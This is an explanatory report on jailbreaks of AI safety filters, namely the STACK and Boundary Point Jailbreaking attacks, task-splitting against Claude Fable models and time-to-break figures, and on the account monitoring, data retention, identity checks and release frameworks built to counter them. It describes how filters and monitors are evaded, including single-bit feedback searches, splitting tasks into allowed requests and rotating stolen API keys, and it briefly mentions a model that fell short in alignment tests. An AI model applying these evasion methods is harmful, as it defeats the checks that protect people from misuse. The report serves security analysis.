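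Ordinary attacks had a 0% success rate against the filter stack on ClearHarm, a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. The team then used a staged black-box attack, which it called STACK, and 71% of attempts succeeded against the same filters, a weakness the first test alone would have missed.

In a further test, the researchers designed the attack without access to the target stack, and it still succeeded 33% of the time. They call this initial evidence, and it comes from one experimental system. The result matters because an attacker who practises elsewhere leaves no failed attempts in the target company's logs.

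McKenzie and colleagues recommend changes to make staged attacks harder. The most direct is to make every refusal look the same and take the same time to arrive, since a staged attack depends on knowing which layer refused. The transfer result also gives developers a reason not to build their filters from public models that an attacker can download and study. However, if all refusals look the same, honest users are no longer told when a filter intervened.

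### An attack that needs one bit of feedback

Even with uniform refusals, an attacker normally learns at least whether each attempt was blocked. A company could hide that too by quietly giving a worse answer, but Anthropic's users objected to a policy of that kind. Until recently, this one bit of information per attempt seemed too little for an automated attack on a strong filter. Most such attacks relied on more detailed information, such as the filter's confidence score or the model's internals.

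Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, showed that an attacker can get past a filter by learning only one bit from each attempt, namely whether the filter flagged it. Their program searches for text that, when placed in front of a forbidden question, keeps the filter from flagging the exchange. They published the general idea in February 2026 but withheld the attack text, the code and some of the details.

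The team first attacked an easy target, the small model GPT-4.1 nano prompted to act as a filter. The search succeeded after about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. Random search in the style of Best-of-N never succeeded. The team then attacked two deployed filters against biological misuse and scored the answers by how many specific technical details they contained.

| | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Input filter on GPT-5 |
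|---|---|---|
| Date of the filter attacked | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Queries needed | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The two columns do not show that Anthropic's filter was stronger than OpenAI's, because Anthropic supplied the questions for its own system, while the researchers wrote a different set to violate OpenAI's policies. The averages also leave out attempts that returned nothing, so a typical attempt yielded less than these averages. The best-of-50 scores apply only to an attacker who can pick out the best answer, which a novice might not be able to do.

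But 25.5% understates what an attacker could get from Claude. Simple follow-up techniques, such as asking again, raised the average to 68% and the best score to 80.4%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

The attack was universal even though the search used very few questions. In the test on GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers ran the search on a single HarmBench question, and the text it found increasingly worked on the rest of the set, including questions about other subjects. They saw similar results with the two deployed filters and still don't know why the text carries over so well. An attacker can therefore run the search once and use the result on many questions, at least until the company notices.

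Strong filters made the attack more expensive. Attacking Constitutional Classifiers took over 20 times as many queries as attacking the simple filter, and about twice as many as there were chats in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. But each query the program sent cost about a twentieth of a cent.

The $330 covers only the queries. Davies and colleagues spent months developing the method. According to AISI's summary for general readers, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Copying the attack today would take much more skill than pasting in a prompt from a forum.

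The researchers also used accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. The search triggers so many flags that the companies would probably have banned an ordinary account. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend batch-level monitoring, which looks for patterns across many exchanges. An attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, but that would cost more and might create a pattern of its own.

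The program defeated only the filters. The researchers got past the model's own refusals with a separate jailbreak found by a person, which AISI considers much easier than defeating the filters. The team also did not test filters whose decisions vary a lot on the same text, which might disrupt a search that learns from each decision.

These limits are no reason to expect a better-trained filter to solve the problem. Every trained filter has an approximate boundary, which the attack exploits, and retraining only moves that boundary. Both companies replicated the attack and have since developed countermeasures against it.

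### Which version of the filters the attack broke

Anthropic published its redesigned filters, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026, and Boundary Point Jailbreaking appeared in February. CNAS describes them in that order, reporting that the new design went through 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak and that a more powerful attack followed. A reader could easily conclude that the attack broke the new design.

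Davies and colleagues most likely broke a version of the filters that predates the redesign. They attacked the filters that guarded Sonnet 4.5 on 27 November 2025, and they cite Anthropic's 2025 paper as the description of their target. Anthropic's published measurements of the redesign on live traffic begin in December. The results in the table are therefore not evidence about the later probe and exchange classifier.

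Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, provides some evidence about later filters. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about five days applying Boundary Point Jailbreaking to filters very similar to Fable 5's, running on Claude Opus 4.8. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak.

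This result is encouraging but weak evidence. The testers had five days, whereas a company researcher took weeks to reproduce the method with its inventors' help. In addition, the testers sought help with cyberattacks, including multi-step tasks, while the original attack sought written answers about biology. A fairer test would give the method's inventors several months with the new filters.

### How long experts need

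AISI's red team often reports how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI stated that the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But jailbreaking had come to require more effort. The experts needed ten minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

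The 2026 system cards extend the series, but they cover cyberattacks instead of biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a jailbreak that took six hours and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps with software tools. The last row of the table describes a test by Trajectory Labs, reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. AISI ran the tests in the other rows.

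| Published | System | Subject | What the testers achieved | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Leading model, unnamed | Biology | Universal jailbreak, from a publicly known weakness | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Leading model released six months later, unnamed | Biology | Universal jailbreak, newly developed | Over 7 hours |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | Universal jailbreak, including agentic tasks | 6 hours |
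| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | Answers to single questions | A few hours |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber | Some steps of agentic tasks, unreliably | About 2 more days |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Cyber | No universal jailbreak | About 74 hours |

The series does not include the models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. It is also a poor basis for ranking the models it does include. Davies, who leads much of this work, has described time to break as a "pretty rough metric".

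Part of the trouble is chance. Each figure is a single run, and luck has a large influence on when someone first finds a weakness. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If two systems are equally strong, the probability that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is

1 ÷ (1 + r).

An increase from ten minutes to seven hours, a factor of 42, would happen by luck about 2% of the time. An increase from six hours to seven or more would happen by luck about 46% of the time. On this rough model, the improvement within AISI's 2025 pair is probably real, while the difference between seven hours in 2025 and six hours in 2026 is not meaningful. The first conclusion still needs some caution because AISI chose that pair as an example of progress.

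Measurements of the time to break a filter also start at different points. The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so someone else had done the slow work of finding it. Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, but an expert with a working version could break a new filter in much less time, and counting only those hours would leave out the months of development. As testers build better tools, a system can become stronger while the time needed to break it stays the same.

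The tests also differ in what counts as success. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer questions is easier to achieve than one that keeps it working through a long cyberattack. In the last row, the testers worked for 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, so the true time needed is unknown and could be much longer.

Finally, the tested system may differ from the one that customers get. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. AISI could not check the final setup because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other outside testers.

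The GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 times don't establish that Boundary Point Jailbreaking has made jailbreaks easier to find, although CNAS cites the results as signs that it has. Neither model's card attributes its result to the new attack. The GPT-5.5 card describes the six hours only as expert red-teaming, and AISI used both manual and automated methods on Fable 5.

Differences between companies are easier to see than trends over time. According to Davies, recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break in late 2025. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's July announcement of the test that also produced the counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000.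 That figure isn't comparable with the $330 for Constitutional Classifiers, because the $330 leaves out months of skilled work.

Expert hours may also become less informative as computers do more of the searching. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. OpenAI fixes the weaknesses it finds and tests again, so the easier ones are already gone when an outside expert starts.

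Professional red-teamers needed seven hours to develop an attack that got past the safeguards on information about biological weapons, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one. The institute doesn't expect safeguards to keep a dangerous capability out of reach permanently, since the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling and some developers will leave their models unprotected. In its view, strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare. For that purpose, a filter has to stop most people for some months or years, but it doesn't have to stop every expert.

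### The institute's test of Claude Fable 5

Two results in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 seem to conflict. AISI developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access, but a public bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak by 5 June 2026, after about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of work.

Both can be true because Anthropic's statement covers only the bounty, not every test of Fable 5. Participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, protected by similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. None of the 2,000 submissions to a smaller private contest on Fable 5 succeeded.

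The two results also concern different tasks. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak here as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once, and its test tasks include writing ransomware and breaking into a target system. AISI's first jailbreak drew answers to single questions about subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. With about two more days of work, the red team extended it to agentic tasks, where it sometimes got the model through several malicious steps but could not reliably get the model to complete a long task from start to finish. AISI had therefore found a serious jailbreak, but not yet a universal one by Anthropic's definition.

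These were interim results. AISI was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might make it work on complete tasks. No title in AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 announces a final result. CNAS mentions that the jailbreak was extended to agentic tasks but not that it was unreliable on them, which makes it sound more complete than AISI reported.

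AISI broke GPT-5.5 completely in six hours, but it warns against using hours to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had little time with Fable 5 and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. A shorter testing period makes a system look stronger than it is, and counting the time spent adapting tools overstates how long the next success will take.

Anthropic's own standard was that the filters should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they met it depends on what counts as a break. They failed within hours if answers to single questions count, but had held for at least two days if only complete attacks count. Complete attacks are probably the better test for this model, since a criminal gains more from a program that carries out a whole attack than from an explanation of one step, though a skilled attacker could still make good use of the explanation.

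The bounty's clean result is also less reassuring than 1,000 hours suggests, because participants lacked two tools a serious attacker would want. They had no programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. They still found two jailbreaks for individual tasks, both on the simpler, more dual-use ones.

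Anthropic's internal test was harder in that respect, because its automated attacker could send up to 400 messages per task, undo blocked steps and split the task into smaller pieces. The attacker, built on a version of Claude Opus 4.7 without refusal training, completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 under its usual safeguards and 5% with Fable 5. So the new filters made a large difference even against an attacker that could undo blocked steps, although an internal attacker may miss methods that outsiders would try.

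Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser under safeguards like Fable 5's. Adapting the method to the launch version of the filters took five days. In the 74-hour exercise on Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests and obtained no complete working exploit from that model alone. But it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had divided a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a test for a repair, so the filters could not easily close the gap.

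Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 gave the testers little extra help. The filters had blocked requests that stated the goal openly, but in these sessions the testers never gave Fable 5.1 the target or the overall plan.

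## Monitoring accounts and traffic over time

Batch-level monitoring examines many requests together after the fact, to give a company a better chance of recognising a task divided among them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a help page on the company's most capable models, gives the example of Best-of-N. A filter checks each scrambled version of a question separately, but hundreds of them appear together in the log.

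Monitoring can also connect seemingly unrelated people. Suppose forty new customers each ask the bakery's chatbot about a different step of the sourdough recipe, within an hour and in nearly the same words. No single message would justify turning a customer away, but together they look like one person trying to get the recipe.

### Counting flags and closing accounts

The simplest kind of monitoring counts how often a filter flags each account. One flag means little, because most flags are mistakes, but repeated flags are much stronger evidence of misuse. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges, a customer who has 1,000 harmless exchanges a month should expect a mistaken flag about every two months. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of five or more in one month is about 1 in 5,800, and 50 would practically never happen.

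The filter's mistakes are concentrated among certain users. If it wrongly flags 2% of a chemistry teacher's 1,000 monthly exchanges, she collects 20 flags a month and passes a threshold of 50 in the third month. A company that closes accounts automatically therefore needs to let old flags expire or have someone check what was flagged.

Closing accounts can make an automated attack much more expensive. Boundary Point Jailbreaking needed 660,000 queries to defeat Anthropic's filters, and AISI ran it on accounts that were exempt from bans. Suppose an attacker has to use ordinary accounts, the filter flags half of the queries, and the company closes an account after 50 flags. The last two numbers are invented for illustration. The attacker then needs

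accounts = queries × share flagged ÷ flags allowed = 660,000 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 6,600.

Each account lasts for about 100 queries. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 6,600 |
| The filter flags 10% of queries | 1,320 |
| The filter flags 90% of queries | 11,880 |
| The company closes accounts after 10 flags | 33,000 |
| The company closes accounts after 500 flags | 660 |
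| Flags expire after a month, and the attacker takes a year | about 560 |

In the last row, the attacker stops using each account at 49 flags and returns to it the next month. Each account then provides 98 queries a month, or 1,176 over the year. The attacker needs over 90% fewer accounts this way, but the company has a year to notice the attack or change the filter.

The queries cost $330, or five cents per account. If each new account cost the attacker $1, the accounts would cost 20 times as much as the queries. If the company checked identities and each false identity cost the attacker $20, the identities would cost $132,000 in total.

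A skilled person working by hand needs far fewer accounts. The testers who spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1 sent about 6,500 requests, which would use up 65 accounts under the original assumptions. Someone who splits a task into requests that the company allows might never trigger a flag, so counting flags would not stop them.

### Looking for patterns across accounts

An attacker with 6,600 accounts also has to make them look unrelated. If the company spots the similarity after 1% of the queries and closes the group, the attacker has lost only 66 accounts, but opening more will not help until the attacker works out what linked them and changes it.

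Deciding which patterns matter is harder when the attacker does more than repeat a query. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

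They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible damage. Multiplying the three would have given a score of zero whenever any one of them was zero, for example when someone had built working malware but had no known victim.

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its score, with a correlation of 0.27. The only actor with the maximum score ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. The actor used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because it had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, carry out a long chain of steps with little human direction.

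Using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a hacked network was a better warning sign. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The scoring gives such techniques a high weight, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that ranked accounts by the number of suspicious requests could place a beginner who made many of them above a professional spy who made few.

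For this reason, people usually investigate the most serious cases. They can compare an account with outside information, such as the internet addresses and working habits of known hacking groups, and warn the victims. But investigators can read only a tiny fraction of the traffic, so they depend on automated systems to select what they read.

### What monitoring found in 2025 and 2026

Companies publish some of these investigations in threat-intelligence reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In the hacking cases, Claude had already done much of the harmful work, so refusals and filters had failed to stop it.

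Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation by a Chinese-speaking group as the kind that checks on single requests can miss. The group targeted about 50 organisations. It had a lead AI agent divide the work among many other agents, and saved lists of targets and stolen passwords so that each session could continue from the last. The group took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

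The bans often came too late for the first victims. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, copied more than a terabyte from a technology provider. In another attack, they used one stolen access token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A daily review of logs would have been too slow to prevent that, though closing the accounts could still protect later targets.

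Some of the attackers used stolen API keys, the passwords that a customer's software uses to connect to a model, instead of accounts of their own. One hacktivist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties and media, and rotated them so that his traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks.

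Stolen keys undermine the calculation of 6,600 accounts. The attacker does not have to create the accounts, each may have a long, innocent history, and closing one cuts off a real customer. A sudden change in an account's activity is a better sign of theft than its total number of flags.

Only one case in the report involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it concerned distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic found the hacking on its less capable models. This is encouraging for Fable 5's stricter filters, but Fable 5 had been public for less than three months of the period, and the report can include only what Anthropic detected. The prompt logs that Talos found on attackers' own computers are useful here because they don't depend on detection by a model company.

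It is also hard to tell from these reports whether misuse is getting worse. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts in the first half of their study as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second half. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but the researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also left out accounts that lacked enough detail to classify.

### Retraining filters on newly seen attacks

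Monitoring gives developers new attacks to train their filters on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter could learn from a few examples. They argued that because no defence had resisted every jailbreak, a company should also prepare to spot new ones and block them quickly.

The team used six known techniques, including ciphers, gradual escalation and long prompts full of examples. For each technique, a language model generated about 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input filter, Llama Guard 2, on the imitations and harmless messages. They placed it in front of three models and tried new attacks.

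After only one example of each technique had been observed, the retrained filter reduced the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%, a factor of more than 240. It reduced the success rate of altered versions, such as a cipher not among the observed examples, by 93.6%, a factor of more than 15. At these rates, a technique that had worked 48% of the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and about 3% in an altered form.

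The researchers also had a model write text-matching rules from the same examples. The rules worked well against the original techniques but lost much more of their effect when the attacks changed. Generating more imitations of each example greatly improved the retrained filter, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless WildChat messages. But the team had also trained it on WildChat messages, so it may have learned what was typical of that collection. Its false-positive rate on other traffic could be higher.

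Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could recognise a successful jailbreak after the reply had gone out. The first attacker therefore gets an answer, as does everyone else who uses the technique before retraining is finished. Rapid retraining suits harms that require many answers over weeks, but it offers much less protection when one answer is enough or when nobody notices the jailbreak.

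Anthropic adopted part of this approach two months later, when it trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on machine-written variants of known jailbreaks. It also uses the results of investigations to revise its safeguards. After studying the 832 banned accounts, the company updated its filters and extended its probes to detect the behaviour of the highest-risk users.

### The conflict over stored data

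A company can compare requests over time only if somebody stores them. Many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the model company keeps neither prompts nor replies. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it required these customers to accept 30 days of storage for that model and Mythos 5. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

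Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open stored conversations, and only if a system has flagged the conversation for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The reviewers' software prevents copying and records every access in a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it needs the data for a safety investigation or must keep it by law.

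Thirty days of logs is enough to catch a fast attack but may not be enough to catch a slow one. If an attacker spread 660,000 queries evenly over a year, the logs would contain only about 55,000 at any time. A company could keep flag counts for longer than prompts, since the counts reveal much less.

Customers in regulated industries objected to the rule. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many of them must restrict who sees legally privileged documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Storing such data with another company can also require them to notify all their clients and rewrite contracts.

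In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to monitor traffic without keeping readable copies (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automated systems look for patterns in data that stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of a suspected problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content in an appeal.

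Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Each customer stores its prompts and replies in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of them. Warnings go to the customer's security team. Pogorelec reports that the system entered public beta in November and that the warnings contain no prompts or replies.

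In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without any retention. Until they move to the new system, those customers have only the older safeguards, which screen each request separately.

The new arrangement works well for a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee. It would help little if the customer were the attacker and only that customer received the warnings. Customers must also now staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

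Privacy also limits the filters. Anthropic does not use this data to train classifiers, so a new jailbreak that appears only in one bank's traffic cannot go straight into rapid retraining. An attacker who uses keys stolen from ten companies leaves a tenth of the evidence with each, and the model company would have to compare warnings from all ten to see the whole pattern.

### Access by verified identity

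Monitoring is more effective when a company knows who is behind each account. Someone who can easily open 6,600 anonymous accounts would struggle to find 6,600 people willing to show identification. Verification also lets a company relax its filters for defenders. Anthropic is blocking penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

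Anthropic first limited its Mythos models to organisations that protect important software. About 50 had access in April 2026. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more, each of which had to meet security requirements. Mythos 5 later replaced the original preview model for this group.

In August, Anthropic also made Mythos 5 available through a tool that scans a customer's code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the tool returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and does not let the user ask the model for an attack. The company therefore has to trust each user less.

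Security workers who need direct access can apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access in October, covering Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic checks the identity of the applicant and the organisation, asks what security work they do, and requires them to confirm that they have certain security controls. Individual applicants can get only the Defense level.

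OpenAI's trusted-access programme, now called Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue if they are at least 18, verify their identity and have a paid plan. OpenAI also requires a physical security key, so a thief who has only the password cannot use the account. Daybreak Red, for more aggressive testing, is open only to approved organisations, which may have to describe their defensive work and abilities. OpenAI keeps its ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for Blue members and relaxes them only for Red members.

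The most permissive model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval. API customers must connect from approved internet addresses, and those with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing. The organisations that get the fewest refusals therefore cannot avoid being monitored across requests.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows the difference these levels can make. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while the trusted-access version built it. When the user then asked to run it on a live website, the trusted-access version also refused, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for specialised work, agreed.

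A company can verify a person's identity much more easily than their intentions. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Requiring a record of honest security work would not have excluded that person.

Criminals also attack identity checks. Anthropic describes a group whose bots passed automated checks on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also lured people to fake verification pages, let them complete the real check, and took over the verified session. These attacks targeted other kinds of business, but similar methods could work against a language model company.

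Honest users also object to identity checks. Techzine notes that verification for Claude's consumer accounts can involve storing a scan of an identity document and measurements of the user's face. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* warns that the checks may make the service harder to use and drive people elsewhere. If they move to an open-weight model on their own computers, no company can monitor how they use it.

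Security researchers also can no longer work anonymously. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares the system to the rules that make banks identify their customers and watch for unusual behaviour. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters.

Some defenders who would accept these terms still cannot get access. Daybreak is not available in every region, and OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed access from some Daybreak Blue members because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that it would restore their access.

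## How test results decide releases and filter rules

The largest AI companies write down in advance what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Each has published a framework that ties the results of capability tests to the safeguards a model needs. A release decision usually goes through five steps:

1. Testers find out whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, usually with its safeguards switched off.
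2. If the result reaches a level named in the framework, the company has to add safeguards of a stated strength.
3. Red-teamers attack those safeguards.
4. Executives judge the remaining risk, then release the model, restrict it or delay it.
5. Later findings, such as a new jailbreak, can reopen the decision.

The capability test comes first because safeguards matter only if the model can produce dangerous output. If a bakery's chatbot was never given the secret recipes, it matters little how easily customers can jailbreak it.

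OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High could make known routes to such harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready before release. A model rated Critical could open new routes, so it needs safeguards even during development. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels, which were modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment before a risk becomes critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

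### The first decisions, in 2025

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic put under AI Safety Level 3. Its system card describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The groups were small, and each score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

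Anthropic applied the stricter Level 3 protections to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Level 3 threshold, as it had been able to do for earlier models. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached it. Anthropic added Constitutional Classifiers to block a narrow set of weapons questions and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4, which came out on the same day and had helped people less in the trial, stayed at Level 2. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision and had to share it with the board.

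OpenAI made a similar judgement two months later, in July 2025, about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the product as High in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In June, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching that level and set out how it would respond. The company gave AISI non-public access to test the safeguards. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, some of which led OpenAI to retrain filters or change how it enforced its policies. Davies describes his team's work on both companies' systems as finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them.

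OpenAI released GPT-5 in August with the same High rating. Its system card reports that AISI found several jailbreaks that bypassed the model's own refusals, but the output filter flagged the results. One jailbreak got past every layer, and OpenAI was still patching it at launch. The company argued that an ordinary user developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and lost their account.

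OpenAI's standard was whether an attacker could find and use a jailbreak without being caught, so a working jailbreak alone was not enough to stop the release. Meeting that standard depends on account monitoring as well as filters. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide.

OpenAI also changed what it trained GPT-5 to refuse. Its paper *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework. The person may be planning a display or building a bomb, and the question alone isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI had trained earlier models to answer or refuse based on the apparent intent. It based GPT-5's training on whether the answer is safe instead, so that the model can give general help and leave out the dangerous details.

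### Releases in 2026

By September 2026, the capability results were much clearer. The testing company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on 226 tasks that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. In another test, Astra found new flaws in a hardened operating system and built a working exploit within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating.

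Before the public saw Astra, the rating led OpenAI to encrypt copies of the model, monitor all its tool use and pause internal work that did not meet the new rules. Four private red-teaming firms then attacked the safeguards. OpenAI told them which layer had blocked each attempt, which gives an attacker a large advantage. To count as a serious finding, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model competent enough to do the task.

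None of the four firms found one. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report, and OpenAI's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The published summary leaves out details that might help attackers, so outsiders can't fully check that conclusion.

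OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before a planned October release (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check how a model behaves of its own accord. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model over a test result, but these tests did not concern jailbreaks.

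OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, along with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists the model's ratings as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and High for the ability to improve AI systems. An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, led to a change. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received several versions of the model on 26 October. In one of them, OpenAI had turned off the biology filters to show what the model's own training would do without them.

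SecureBio asked this version for help in getting dangerous orders past DNA suppliers' screening. The model refused only 2.1% of the time, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in the same test. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and on 6 November OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100% of the requests.

The versions with full safeguards had blocked all of these requests from the start, so customers would probably not have noticed the flaw. It still mattered because the model itself would have refused almost none of these requests if a jailbreak had got past the filters, and because OpenAI turns filters off for some trusted users. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release, which left little time to act on bad results.

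OpenAI itself also found that its new models were worse than their predecessor at resisting jailbreaks in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI then made the models refuse more high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz reads as only a partial fix. Because a newer model can be easier to jailbreak, a company has to repeat its tests for each one.

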